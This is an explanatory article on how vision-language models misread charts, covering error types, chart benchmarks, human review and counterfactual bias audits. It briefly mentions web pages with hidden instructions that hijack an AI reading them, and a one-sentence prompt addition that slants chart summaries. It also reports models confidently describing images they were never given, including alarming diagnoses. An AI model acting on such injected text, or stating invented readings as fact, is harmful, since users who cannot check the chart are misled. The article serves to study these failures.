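# How AI Systems Misread Charts and Statistics, and What Human Oversight Can Catch

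## What does it mean for an AI system to misread data, and when is that misuse?

Newspapers, company reports and government statistics use charts because readers can see a trend in a line much faster than in a column of figures. Many people now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude what a chart shows. The answers are fluent but sometimes wrong. An answer may contain a figure that appears nowhere in the chart, or the right figures and a conclusion they cannot support.

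*Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists finance, medicine, scientific publishing, business management and public policy among the fields where automated chart reading is useful. It also mentions spoken descriptions of charts for people with impaired sight. These listeners may be unable to check a description against the chart, so they may accept a wrong one as accurate.

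### How a chart carries numbers

A chart uses a visual property to represent each quantity. Line charts use position, so a higher point means a larger number. Bar charts use length, bubble charts use area, and pie charts use both area and the angle of each slice. Maps often use colour, with darker shades for higher values. Readers need an axis or a legend to interpret these marks. An axis is a scale along the edge of the chart that converts a height into a value, such as 40 or 50 per cent. A legend matches each colour to a name or a range of values. *LegendBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle legends, summarises research on human readers which found that legends affect how accurately people read a chart. Reading a chart means using the axis or legend to convert each mark back into the number it represents.

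The AI systems that do this are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Many papers call them "multimodal large language models." In the usual design, a vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers that represent its content. A connecting component passes these to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which combines them with the user's question and produces an answer a word or part of a word at a time. Some systems first write out the figures behind the chart in a separate step called table extraction, but a model can answer without doing so. A chart summary is output that describes what a chart shows, with or without an opinion on it.

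### Reading errors and interpretation errors

Suppose a line chart shows a town's unemployment rate rising from 6 per cent in 2019 to 9 per cent in 2021, then falling to 5 per cent in 2024. A model reading the chart gives the 2024 rate as 7 per cent, higher than in 2019. This is a reading error because the model took a wrong value from the chart. Picking the wrong label or calling a falling line a rising one would also be a reading error. The comparison with 2019 follows logically from the wrong value, but it is still false.

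Now suppose the model answers that unemployment fell from 9 per cent in 2021 to 5 per cent in 2024, and that this proves the town's new training scheme worked. Both numbers are correct, but the line contains no information about a training scheme, and unemployment may have fallen just as far in towns without one. This is an interpretation error, in which the model reads the numbers correctly but draws a conclusion they do not support.

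Real errors divide roughly along this line. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (Duan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 309 wrong answers from four vision-language models of 2025, which newer models have since replaced. The questions came from a standard test of chart literacy, with the charts redrawn using synthetic data so that the models could not answer from memory. The researchers sorted the answers by where each went wrong. Some were failures of perception. For example, a model would report 40 where the mark lined up with 50, or find the right region on a shaded map but match its colour to the 4 to 6 per cent band instead of the 6 to 8 per cent band. In other cases, the model read the values correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them, such as reading A as 79 and B as 60 and concluding that A is smaller.

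In one of their examples, the question was how many Asian countries in a bar chart had slower average internet than South Korea. Claude Sonnet 4 put South Korea at about 14.5 megabits per second, listed ten countries as slower, gave a speed for each, and then answered eleven. Two of the ten were China and Vietnam, but it had put both at 16.8, faster than South Korea. Without them, eight countries remain, which is the right answer. The model's figures were good enough, but it compared and counted them incorrectly.

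A false conclusion can also come from misreading the chart, even if the reasoning is sound. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through vision-language models. They found that some models failed to state the coordinates of individual data points correctly, which often led to a wrong final answer. Performance improved substantially when the researchers supplied the correct coordinates. A user who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which kind of error produced it and has to ask for the numbers the model read. Anyone with the chart and some patience can catch a reading error, but catching an interpretation error, like the one about the training scheme, takes someone who knows what the data can show.

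### When a misreading counts as misuse

Whether an AI system's misreading of data counts as "misuse" depends partly on which definition one uses. Policy writing on AI tends to reserve the word for people who intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread adoption. Its glossary defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. Researchers who study how people work with machines have an older, broader sense of misuse that doesn't require any intent to harm. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation, used the word to mean overreliance, where people depend on the machine so heavily that their monitoring or decisions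 suffer.

With charts there are three cases to keep apart, and they differ in who, if anyone, wants the reading to be wrong.

The most common form of misuse is probably carelessness. Someone pastes a chart into a chatbot, copies the summary into a report and never looks back at the chart. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Vibe Visualizing*. They gave 20 people with no training in data work a file about films or cars and had them make and interpret charts with ChatGPT, over 60 sessions. The researchers marked 33 of the 178 resulting charts as carrying a faulty interpretation by ChatGPT. Participants tried to verify the data three times in all. Several said they distrusted the system, but most of those participants did not check either.

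Some of what participants left unchecked was hard to see. Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films for one and added them up for the other. The study is better evidence that people didn't check ChatGPT's work than that this caused harm. The answers had no consequences for participants, which may have made them lazier than they would be at work. None of the 11 false statements they wrote down as findings was copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from participants misreading charts that had design problems.

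Many writers would not call the careless user's case misuse. Under Bengio and colleagues' scheme, the wrong reading is a malfunction, specifically a reliability failure, because the system did not do what its developer or user intended. Others would call it an accident. In Parasuraman and Riley's usage, the case is clearly misuse. Both labels can apply, since "malfunction" describes what the model did and "misuse" describes what the person did. Calling the case only an accident somewhat understates the user's responsibility, because the user could have looked at the chart.

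Some users deliberately use a model to get a slanted reading. A campaigner, for example, might ask for a summary that makes a flat crime rate sound like a crisis. This may take very little effort. *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested adding one sentence to a model's instructions, saying that the country in question was working very hard to improve matters. In the examples examined, descriptions of the same charts by GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded, went from gloomy to noticeably warmer. The researchers were trying to remove a bias against poorer countries, but a press officer who wanted a flattering summary could add the same sentence, and readers of the summary would not see it.

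A third party can also design a chart that fools the model while the user acts in good faith. For example, a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 48 makes the bar for 52 twice as tall as the bar for 50, which gives a false impression of correct numbers. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, point out that lay users now turn to AI models for help with charts they find online. If the model misses the distortion, the user ends up trusting a flawed chart. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) found that deceptive designs often misled the models of that time. The designer may well have had only human readers in mind, but the user ends up with the same false belief. Some more direct attacks hide instructions in a web page that hijack an AI system when it reads the page, but a misleading chart can fool a model even when its axis labels are in plain view.

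Only the deliberate user and the designer of the deceptive chart intend to mislead. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because a chart seldom contains evidence of intent. Blasilli and Angelini list nine reasons why a chart may mislead, and four of them are innocent: the author cared too much about looks, did not know the conventions, ran short of space, or accidentally left out context. An axis that starts at 48 can come from a propagandist or from somebody who accepted a software default. If it was the default, nobody involved meant to deceive and the case counts as an accident, although the user is just as misinformed.

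### High stakes and the two usual safeguards

How much a misreading matters depends on what people do with it. A wrong figure for the average film budget is a nuisance. A use is high-stakes when a wrong reading can seriously affect health, safety, money, rights or public decisions. Yi and colleagues describe an automated system that could monitor heart traces around the clock with less staff supervision. A heart trace is a line chart, so both errors from the unemployment example could occur there and affect a patient. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current techniques lower the failure rates of AI systems, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

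Organisations that want to use the models anyway usually propose to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review an AI output before it takes effect. For example, an analyst approves a summary before the ministry publishes it, or a doctor confirms a reading before anyone changes the treatment. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and to discount, or never look for, evidence against it. Automation bias differs from carelessness because conscientious reviewers can have it too. Someone who opens the chart to check the model's sentence may still give that sentence more weight than the plotted line.

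Human review is one of two safeguards that recur in this field. In its fullest form, a reviewer compares the summary with the chart and preferably the data, checks each quoted value against the axis and legend, asks whether the conclusion follows, and then approves, corrects or rejects the text. This checks for both kinds of error but requires a person's time for every output.

The other is the bias audit. For charts, this is usually a counterfactual audit, in which the auditor changes one attribute, keeps the data the same and compares the outputs. Mahbub and colleagues ran one on six vision-language models, all of them now old. They removed any country names from 100 charts and asked each model for a summary and an opinion of each chart, naming a different one of 60 countries each time. Separate models then scored the tone of every answer from 1 to 10. Since the chart stayed the same, an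 unbiased model's answers should have received similar scores for every country. In one pair of answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash was given a chart of unemployment that fluctuated slightly and fell overall. When told the country was Australia, the model emphasized the fall and praised the government. When told it was South Sudan, the model emphasized the fluctuations and called them alarming. An auditor can find such a difference without knowing the correct summary of the chart, because the test compares the model's answers with each other. Because it needs many answers, the audit checks the model's general tendencies, before or during its use, and a reviewer still has to check individual summaries.

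## Where does a model go wrong between the image and the sentence?

A hypothetical line chart shows yearly visits to a town's two libraries from 2020 to 2024. A blue line for Northgate climbs by 10,000 visits a year, from 40,000 to 80,000, and an orange line for Riverside falls from 70,000 to 62,000. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100,000 in steps of 20,000, and the points have no value labels. To describe this chart accurately in a sentence, a model has to find the points, match each one to a library and a year, estimate its height, compare or add up the results, and choose words for them. Models may not work in that order, and some answer without showing their working, but the steps are useful for sorting errors.

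### From the marks to the words

When a model looks for the marks on a chart, it can miss some, count some twice or report marks that don't exist. These errors become more common as the number of marks grows. Tartaglini and colleagues tested their three models on scatter plots, which show each observation as a single point. All three models counted correctly every time when the plot had one point, but never when it had sixteen.

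Larger commercial models can count items in a chart correctly without being able to locate them. Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, showed 1,725 scatter plots to ten OpenAI and Google models and asked how many clusters each contained and where they were. Given a few solved examples, OpenAI's o3 counted correctly 97 per cent of the time. But when the models had to place the centre of each cluster to within 10 pixels, even the best found only about a fifth of them. Doubling this strict tolerance did not change the conclusion. On average, the number of clusters a model counted matched the number it marked on only 61 per cent of plots. Newer models have replaced all ten, but a correct count is still poor evidence that a model found the right points.

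At the matching step, the model connects each mark to the legend and the axes. If it swaps the two colours in the library chart, it may read every number correctly but attach each one to the wrong name. Models can also have trouble when an axis labels only some positions. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes a line that peaks in a month the axis does not name, so the reader has to work it out from the neighbouring labels. GPT-5.4 identified the month correctly, while the other models in the example answered with text printed nearby.

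The next step where a model can go wrong is estimating the value. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models often located the right part of a chart for a simple lookup but gave only an approximate value. Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, repeated a well-known 1984 experiment on human chart reading and found that models read values more accurately from bars than from pie slices. A rough estimate is often good enough. A model that is 4,000 visits out can still describe Northgate's rise correctly. But in 2022 the two libraries were only 6,000 visits apart, so errors of 4,000 in opposite directions could lead a model to name the wrong library as the busier one.

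A model with good estimates can still compare, count or add them incorrectly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with its list of Asian countries. It can also add claims in the last step, when it puts the result into words. Riverside lost 8,000 visits in four years, about 11 per cent, which is fairly described as "slipped" but not as "collapsed". The model may also add a cause, like the training scheme in the unemployment example.

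### Which step is the bottleneck?

A wrong value could mean that the vision encoder never captured the point's position, or that the language model failed to use it. To tell these apart, Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to recover one piece of information from the numbers inside a model. Probes on the vision encoder recovered the points' positions with 100 per cent accuracy on test images, even when the model's own answer was wrong. Probes on the language model did worse, and in one of the three models, LLaVA-OneVision, their accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover. When they presented the work again in May 2026, Tartaglini and colleagues attributed these errors to the handoff between vision and language.

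This is good evidence that the encoder was not the problem, but somewhat weaker evidence about what the problem was. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and a less successful probe may mean that the language model stores the information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read. The bottleneck also varied between models. InternVL3 listed coordinates almost perfectly even on crowded plots, while LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on complex ones.

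Table extraction writes the values out first, which could keep them from getting lost on the way to the language model. Supplying the correct coordinates helped the models with questions about one or a few points, but it made performance worse on questions about the overall pattern of 16 to 128 points, such as how strongly two quantities were correlated or which point was an outlier. A long list of coordinates may be a poor way to convey a shape. Extra training helped but did not solve the problem, as the three models reached between 78 and 86 per cent with up to 100,000 practice examples. All three are small open models from 2024 and 2025. Outside researchers cannot probe the closed commercial models in the same way, so it is unclear whether the same handoff to the language model limits them.

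### What the errors look like in a finished caption

Someone reading a chart summary sees none of these steps and can only classify what is wrong with the text. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, drew up a scheme for doing this after looking through about 50 machine-written captions. It has seven types:

- A value error is a wrong number.
- A label error is a wrong name, category or legend entry.
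- A trend error gets the direction of a change or comparison wrong.
- A magnitude error misstates how large a change is, for example by calling a gentle rise "sharp".
- An out-of-context error brings in something that the chart does not contain.
- A nonsense error is an incomplete or meaningless piece of text.
- A grammatical error is a mistake of language, which the researchers recorded but did not count as factual.

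Seven crowd workers who had passed qualification tests compared 1,187 captions from six systems, containing 5,323 sentences, with the charts and marked each type of error they found. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factually correct was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it shows that people can disagree about whether a caption is wrong.

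The workers found a factual error in 52 per cent of sentences and 82 per cent of captions. The second figure is higher because one bad sentence is enough to spoil a caption. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, made at least one error in 83 per cent of its captions for VisText, a collection of fairly simple charts. On more complicated charts from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, its rate was 50 per cent. In a smaller sample, the researchers calculated how often GPT-4V was wrong when it mentioned each kind of fact:

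| Kind of fact | Wrong on VisText charts | Wrong on Pew charts |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 17 of 42 (40%) | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Label | 17 of 51 (33%) | 11 of 122 (9%) |
| Trend | 11 of 53 (21%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Magnitude | 4 of 17 (24%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The gap in values probably arises because Pew usually prints the numbers on its charts, so GPT-4V could copy them instead of estimating heights. When Huang and colleagues drew the same data with and without printed values, GPT-4V's caption was more accurate with them. Newer models still have this weakness. Jiang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that they handled altered charts best when the answer was in printed text and did worse when it depended on the marks. The 82 per cent figure is out of date, since all six systems are obsolete.

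### One faulty summary, error by error

This invented summary of the library chart contains all five of the main factual errors: "In 2020 Northgate was the busier library, with 70,000 visits. By 2024 it was drawing 90,000. Riverside's visits collapsed over the same period, and total library use in the town fell as readers moved to e-books."

| Claim | What the chart shows | Error | Where it probably entered |
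|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate was busier in 2020, with 70,000 visits | Riverside had 70,000 and Northgate 40,000 | Label | Matching the lines to the legend |
| Northgate drew 90,000 in 2024 | It drew 80,000 | Value | Estimating the height |
| Riverside's visits collapsed | They fell by about 11 per cent | Magnitude | Choosing words |
| Total library use fell | The total rose from 110,000 to 142,000 | Trend | Adding up |
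| Readers moved to e-books | The chart has no information about e-books | Out-of-context | Choosing words |

The last column is partly guesswork. The 90,000 could be a poor estimate of the final point's height, but Northgate gains 10,000 visits every year, so the model could equally have continued the pattern one year too far. The error type shows what a reader has to correct, but not which part of the model a developer has to fix.

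### Comparing two charts

To summarize how two charts differ, a model has to do every step twice and then relate the results. In *ChartDiff*, Ye (2026) built a benchmark of 8,541 chart pairs on subjects such as trade, weather and share prices. Each model had up to five sentences to describe the main differences. GPT-5.4 then graded the summaries from 0 to 5, with access to the underlying data. GPT-5.4's own summaries averaged 4.95, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.58.

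The grading instructions capped the score at 2 for any summary that contradicted the data. If the grader followed this rule, at most about one in 60 of GPT-5.4's summaries contradicted the data, and at most about one in seven of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Even these upper limits suggest a very large improvement since 2023. But the rubric allowed "small inaccuracies" in a summary scoring 4, so some summaries with that score may contain wrong values. The charts were also simple, with 6 to 12 data points in each dataset or 3 to 5 slices in a pie.

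GPT-5.4's grades warrant some distrust because it gave its own summaries the top mark, especially as it had also helped to write the reference summaries. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4V overrated its own corrections to captions. Ye checked 300 grades against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.91, so GPT-5.4's grades broadly matched human judgments of which summaries were better. They could still have a modest bias towards its own summaries.

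Most models did worse on charts with several lines or sets of bars, probably because there is more to match. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 4.23 on single-line charts and 3.88 on charts with several lines, while GPT-5.4 barely dropped, from 4.97 to 4.90. Results were much more uneven when an older program, DePlot, extracted the tables and GPT-5.4 wrote the comparison from them. This combination averaged 3.58. It did well on bar charts but scored only 1.24 on pie charts, possibly because DePlot's training had not included any. GPT-5.4 can describe pie charts very well, but here it had only DePlot's tables to work from.

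### Why a wrong reading sounds certain

People often hesitate when they can't quite make out a chart, but a language model can write fluent sentences whether or not its visual estimate is any good. *ChartDiff* contains a clear example. MatCha, an older model specialised in charts, was trained on the benchmark's example summaries and learned the style of a chart comparison but very little of what the charts showed. By a standard measure of word overlap, its summaries resembled the reference summaries more closely than GPT-5.4's did. But their quality score averaged 1.45, compared with 1.17 for GPT-5.4 when it was told to make up comparisons without seeing any charts.

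Models can fluently describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures but left the pictures out. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On average, they described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60 per cent of the time, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from the ones they gave for real images. Most of the questions had nothing to do with charts, but in one experiment the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret missing medical images, including heart traces. It tended to diagnose disease, and its common diagnoses included urgent conditions such as heart attacks. A user whose upload fails could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

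Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied a small open model that describes an image, reasons about it, answers and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. They swapped the description for a substantially different one and checked whether the rating moved. It hardly moved in about 40 per cent of comparisons, and in 82 to 90 per cent for a version of the model with extra training to make its confidence match its accuracy. Expressions of doubt in the models' output, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", did not systematically lower their confidence. In one case the original model interrupted itself six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9. These were small models working mainly on mathematical problems, so the percentages may not carry over to large models reading charts.

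*VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced the specially trained version, includes a manual review of 1,000 answers. When the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence (above 0.4 out of 1), the main cause was that it had misperceived or invented visual details. In the remaining cases, it had followed its prior expectations over the image.

Those expectations are the second reason for misplaced certainty. A model trained on a lot of text about unemployment or film budgets can often give a plausible answer without reading the chart. *CounterCount* (2026) tested this with pairs of images, one showing a familiar subject as normal and one with the number of some feature changed. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal images to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people stayed close to perfect. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual number. When the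 researchers redirected the models' attention to the relevant part of the image, the answers shifted towards what it showed. As with the scatter plots, the information had reached the model, but the model made too little use of it.

Jiang and colleagues tested models on charts, which *CounterCount* did not include. They took 440 questions about published charts and redrew each chart ten times with different data. Redrawing alone made little difference to accuracy. On the ChartMuseum collection, GPT-5.4 scored 70 per cent on the originals and 72 per cent on redrawn copies with the same data, but 55 per cent on copies with new data. Across the nine commercial models, when a model had answered the original correctly, it answered 58 per cent of the altered versions correctly, gave a new wrong answer to 33 per cent, and repeated its old answer, now wrong, for 9 per cent. On ChartQA, a collection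 of more conventional charts, models repeated the old answer for only 0.5 per cent.

One of the repeated answers came from a chart showing which activities fill a person's life at different ages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named watching television as the longest-running "time waster" in the original. The altered chart had a different answer, but the model named television again and gave an explanation that fitted the original better. It may have remembered the published original, or it may have misread the altered chart, which had a similar overall shape and no clear endpoints. Jiang and colleagues say their analysis cannot distinguish between the two. On ChartMuseum, new wrong answers were over three times as common as repeated ones, so memory explains at most some of the failures.

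Some questions cannot be answered from the chart, and a careful reader would say so. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a model should decline when the evidence it needs is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope. If somebody asks why Riverside fell behind Northgate in 2021, a good answer would point out that Riverside had more visits that year, with 68,000 to Northgate's 50,000. In *ChartHal*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. Most of the questions could not be answered from the chart. GPT-5 avoided invented or incorrect content in 68 per cent of its answers to normal questions, but in only 31 per cent where the chart lacked the information and 17 per cent where the question contradicted the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 50 per cent on the contradictory questions. Both models have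 since been superseded.

Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer raised its overall score only from 34.4 to 34.5 per cent. Solved examples may help more. Some of the scatter plots that Palmeiro and colleagues used had no clusters or outliers, so the correct response was an empty list. Without enough examples, several OpenAI models never gave that response when asked for the centres of clusters. After a few examples, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it at least 98 per cent of the time.

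## How often do current models misread charts?

The error rate depends heavily on the chart and the question. In the second half of 2026, the best vision-language models answered about 95 per cent of questions correctly on one established chart benchmark. On a newer one, built from charts that engineers, doctors and traders use at work, the best score was about 73 per cent, and many models scored below 20 per cent. Both benchmarks mostly use ordinary charts, so these scores are not a good measure of accuracy on deliberately distorted ones.

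### The established benchmarks

ChartQA, published in 2022, pairs real bar, line and pie charts with questions that usually take one or two steps, such as finding a value or adding two values together. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score 88 to 90 per cent or more on ChartQA. It also attributes many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks to mistakes in the answer keys. If so, even a perfect reader would score below 100 per cent.

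A high score on ChartQA is fairly weak evidence that a model can read a chart, because a model can answer most of the questions from the printed text alone. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced. The model copied out the words and numbers printed on each chart, then answered the questions from this text without seeing the image. It got 74.1 per cent right, compared with 87.4 per cent when it could see the charts.

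CharXiv (2024) tests models with five questions on each of 2,323 figures from scientific papers. Descriptive questions cover a figure's basic elements, while reasoning questions require reasoning across several parts of it. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark came out, answered 84.5 per cent of the descriptive questions correctly but only 47.1 per cent of the reasoning questions. Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks, lists a top score of 95.3 per cent on CharXiv's 5,000 public questions. That score combines both kinds of question, so accuracy on the reasoning questions could be somewhat lower.

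Tang and colleagues designed the questions in ChartMuseum to require more than reading a chart's printed text. Thirteen computer scientists wrote 1,162 questions about 928 charts from 184 websites, without help from a language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3 per cent with the images and 15.2 per cent with only the text copied from them. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0 per cent, and people scored 93 per cent. Garre and colleagues report that the top model had reached 86 per cent by July 2026. The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human score is based on the majority vote of three people on each of 100 questions, and one person working alone would probably do a little worse.

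Even ChartMuseum doesn't test one important skill, estimating the height of an unlabelled point. When a chart has no printed values, the benchmark includes only comparison questions, such as which of several lines rises fastest, because the researchers wanted answers that needed no margin of error.

### New questions on the same benchmark

A model may also do well on a public benchmark because it has met the questions, or very similar ones, during training. One way to check is to write new questions and keep them from developers, which makes them a "held-out" set. Mercor has extended CharXiv in this way and gives both scores for four models:

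| Model | Public questions | Held-out version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | 9.2 |

The share of wrong answers roughly doubled or tripled. The public scores may be inflated, because CharXiv's questions have been online since June 2024 and developers have had time to train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. The new questions could also be harder, include a larger share of reasoning questions, or have more mistakes in their answer key.

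The scores alone don't settle this. It is odd that four models from two developers finished within 0.2 points of each other. If they had memorised different amounts, removing that help should have exposed any remaining differences in ability. The near tie is easier to explain if all four models fail the same block of new questions, whether those questions are hard or just faulty. However, about 83 per cent is not a firm ceiling, since Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 86.4 per cent on the held-out version.

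Familiarity may well play a part, since GPT-5.4 also did much worse on ChartMuseum when Jiang and colleagues redrew its charts with new data. Testing people could help separate the explanations for CharXiv. If people who had seen neither set also did about ten points worse on Mercor's questions, that would mean the new questions are harder. Until someone runs that test, 83 per cent is the safer guide for anyone uploading a scientific figure that no model has seen.

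### Charts that professionals use

Chartography, from the company Surge AI, tests more specialised charts. Its 100 tasks include Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of patients still alive over time, and candlestick charts, which traders use to follow prices. They also include contour maps, factory control charts and three-dimensional surfaces. Ten tasks come from healthcare, ten from finance and most of the rest from engineering, manufacturing and science.

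A working professional in the field wrote each task. They chose or drew a chart, wrote a question of the kind they answer at work, and listed every value to read and every calculation to do. Three other experts then checked the answer. The question may require specialist knowledge, such as a standard formula, but all other information must be in the chart.

For 51 of the tasks, the experts also set a range of acceptable answers, based on how precisely a person can read the chart. On one map of wind speeds, anything from 140 to 150 miles an hour counts as correct, because the contour lines do not allow a finer reading. Older benchmarks often apply the same percentage margin to every chart, which can be too generous for charts with fine gridlines and too strict for charts without them. If a question has several parts, the model must get all of them right.

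Each model attempted every task 20 times, with no tools for enlarging the image or running code. Its score is the number of correct answers divided by 2,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each answer with the experts' answer without seeing the chart. It was also one of the models tested and came third, but fixed answers and ranges leave little room for favouritism. A model that wrongly called a question unanswerable received zero, just like one that gave a false number, so the scores do not measure how often wrong answers were confident.

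GPT-5.6 Sol came first in July 2026 with 45.0 per cent, or 900 correct answers out of 2,000. The other 29 entries, some of which were the same model at a different setting, scored between 9.0 and 39.5 per cent. An average like this does not show whether a model solved 45 per cent of the tasks every time or solved every task a little under half the time. The difference matters to users because asking the same question again can expose an answer that keeps changing, but not a misreading that the model repeats each time.

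Scores then rose quickly. By late November, Gemini 4 Argon led Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard with 71.6 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra had 71. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at 73.4 per cent, also without tools, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5. These four are effectively tied, because the benchmark has only 100 tasks and a different but equally hard selection could move a score by several points. Even on the same tasks, Surge AI reports 66.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic reports 64.4.

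Some of the rise could come from models having seen the questions in training, because Surge AI published all the tasks with their answers. That is unlikely to explain the earlier rise from 34.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 46.2 per cent for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, before the benchmark's launch. A held-out set like Mercor's would be a useful check on the models that have since passed 70 per cent.

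The best scores are also a poor guide to the average model. Of the 42 entries on Surge AI's November leaderboard, only four scored above 50 per cent, and 19 scored below 20. Later versions did not always score higher than earlier ones. Grok 4.7 scored 14.7 per cent, below Grok 4.6 at 20.5 and Grok 4.5 at 17.

The best models fail about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, but this cannot be taken as their error rate on the charts people show them, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model made a meaningful error on it. Suppose, for illustration, that professionals had submitted 1,000 tasks and every model solved 900 of them. The benchmark would contain only the other 100. A model that failed 27 of those would score 73 per cent, although it had failed fewer than 3 per cent of the original tasks. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use would take a random sample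 of the charts that people actually upload.

Garre and colleagues don't report a human score. Three experts confirmed each answer, but confirming an answer is easier than producing it, and a specialist taking the test without help might also miss some of the narrower ranges. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that more data could fix. But it has released the charts, questions and grading code, so anyone who doubts a result can rerun the test.

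### Where the models fail

Garre and colleagues found that models usually recognised what a chart showed and chose a sensible method, but then went wrong at a visual step. Some missed thin or faint marks. On one Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands whose width represents their size, every model found the largest flow into a sector but failed the task because it missed three thinner ones beside it.

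Reading the wrong part of a chart can have the same effect. A wind rose is a circular chart with a spoke for each compass direction. Each spoke's length shows how much of the time the wind blew from that direction, and coloured sections divide it by wind speed. One question asked for the three directions with the longest total duration of winds above 8.5 metres per second. The right answer was south, south-southwest and west. One model answered south, south-southwest and southwest, which are neighbouring spokes at the lower left. The southwest spoke showed almost no winds above that speed, while the west spoke had a longer section for them. The answer scored zero, although two of its three directions were right.

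In other cases, the model found the right curve but read the wrong value from it. On a growth chart, the 50th-percentile curve marks the height that half of children exceed at each age. One model was asked for this height for a four-year-old girl, to the nearest half-centimetre. It answered 101.5 centimetres, but the experts accepted 100 to 101.

This failure is debatable. Garre and colleagues give the exact answer as 101.0 and say that such a chart can be read to within half a centimetre, which would make 101.5 acceptable. But the accepted range is centred on 100.5, the answer Surge AI gives in its launch post. Half a centimetre on its own would seldom matter to a doctor, but because answers are scored only as pass or fail, it counts the same as an error that would matter a great deal.

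A larger error came from a chart for designing riprap aprons, which are beds of loose rock that stop water from a pipe washing away the soil. The task was to find the apron's minimum width at the downstream end for a pipe 48 inches (4 feet) across and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second. The curve for that pipe doesn't cover flows this small, so engineers use the lowest value on the curve, an apron length of 26 feet. The width is the pipe's diameter plus this length, or 4 + 26 = 30 feet.

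Many models extended the curve beyond its plotted range instead. One of them got a length of about 32 feet and then made up a formula that added three times the diameter, giving 12 + 32 = 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have put the answer outside the 29 to 31 feet that the experts accepted. The wrong length alone gives 36 feet, and the wrong formula alone gives 38.

Seeing the chart more accurately would not have prevented this error, because the question does not state the rule about using the lowest plotted value. Garre and colleagues treat the rule as part of how the chart is meant to be read, but a person without engineering training would probably have missed it too. This makes the riprap answer harder for a reviewer to catch than the growth-chart answer, which anyone could check with a ruler.

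Three-dimensional surface plots produced some of the lowest scores. A flat picture of a surface distorts distances, so two points that look close together may have very different coordinates. Trained readers correct for this by following the gridlines on the surface. None of the models did so, and their answers were scattered around the true values.

### How small errors add up

Many professional questions require reading several values from a chart, and one misreading can spoil the result. If a model reads each value correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it reads all *n* values correctly with probability *pⁿ*. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on each value would read all five values correctly about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), so almost one answer in four would contain at least one misread value.

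| Accuracy on each value | 3 values | 5 values | 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

To get all five values right 95 per cent of the time, the model would need to read each one correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

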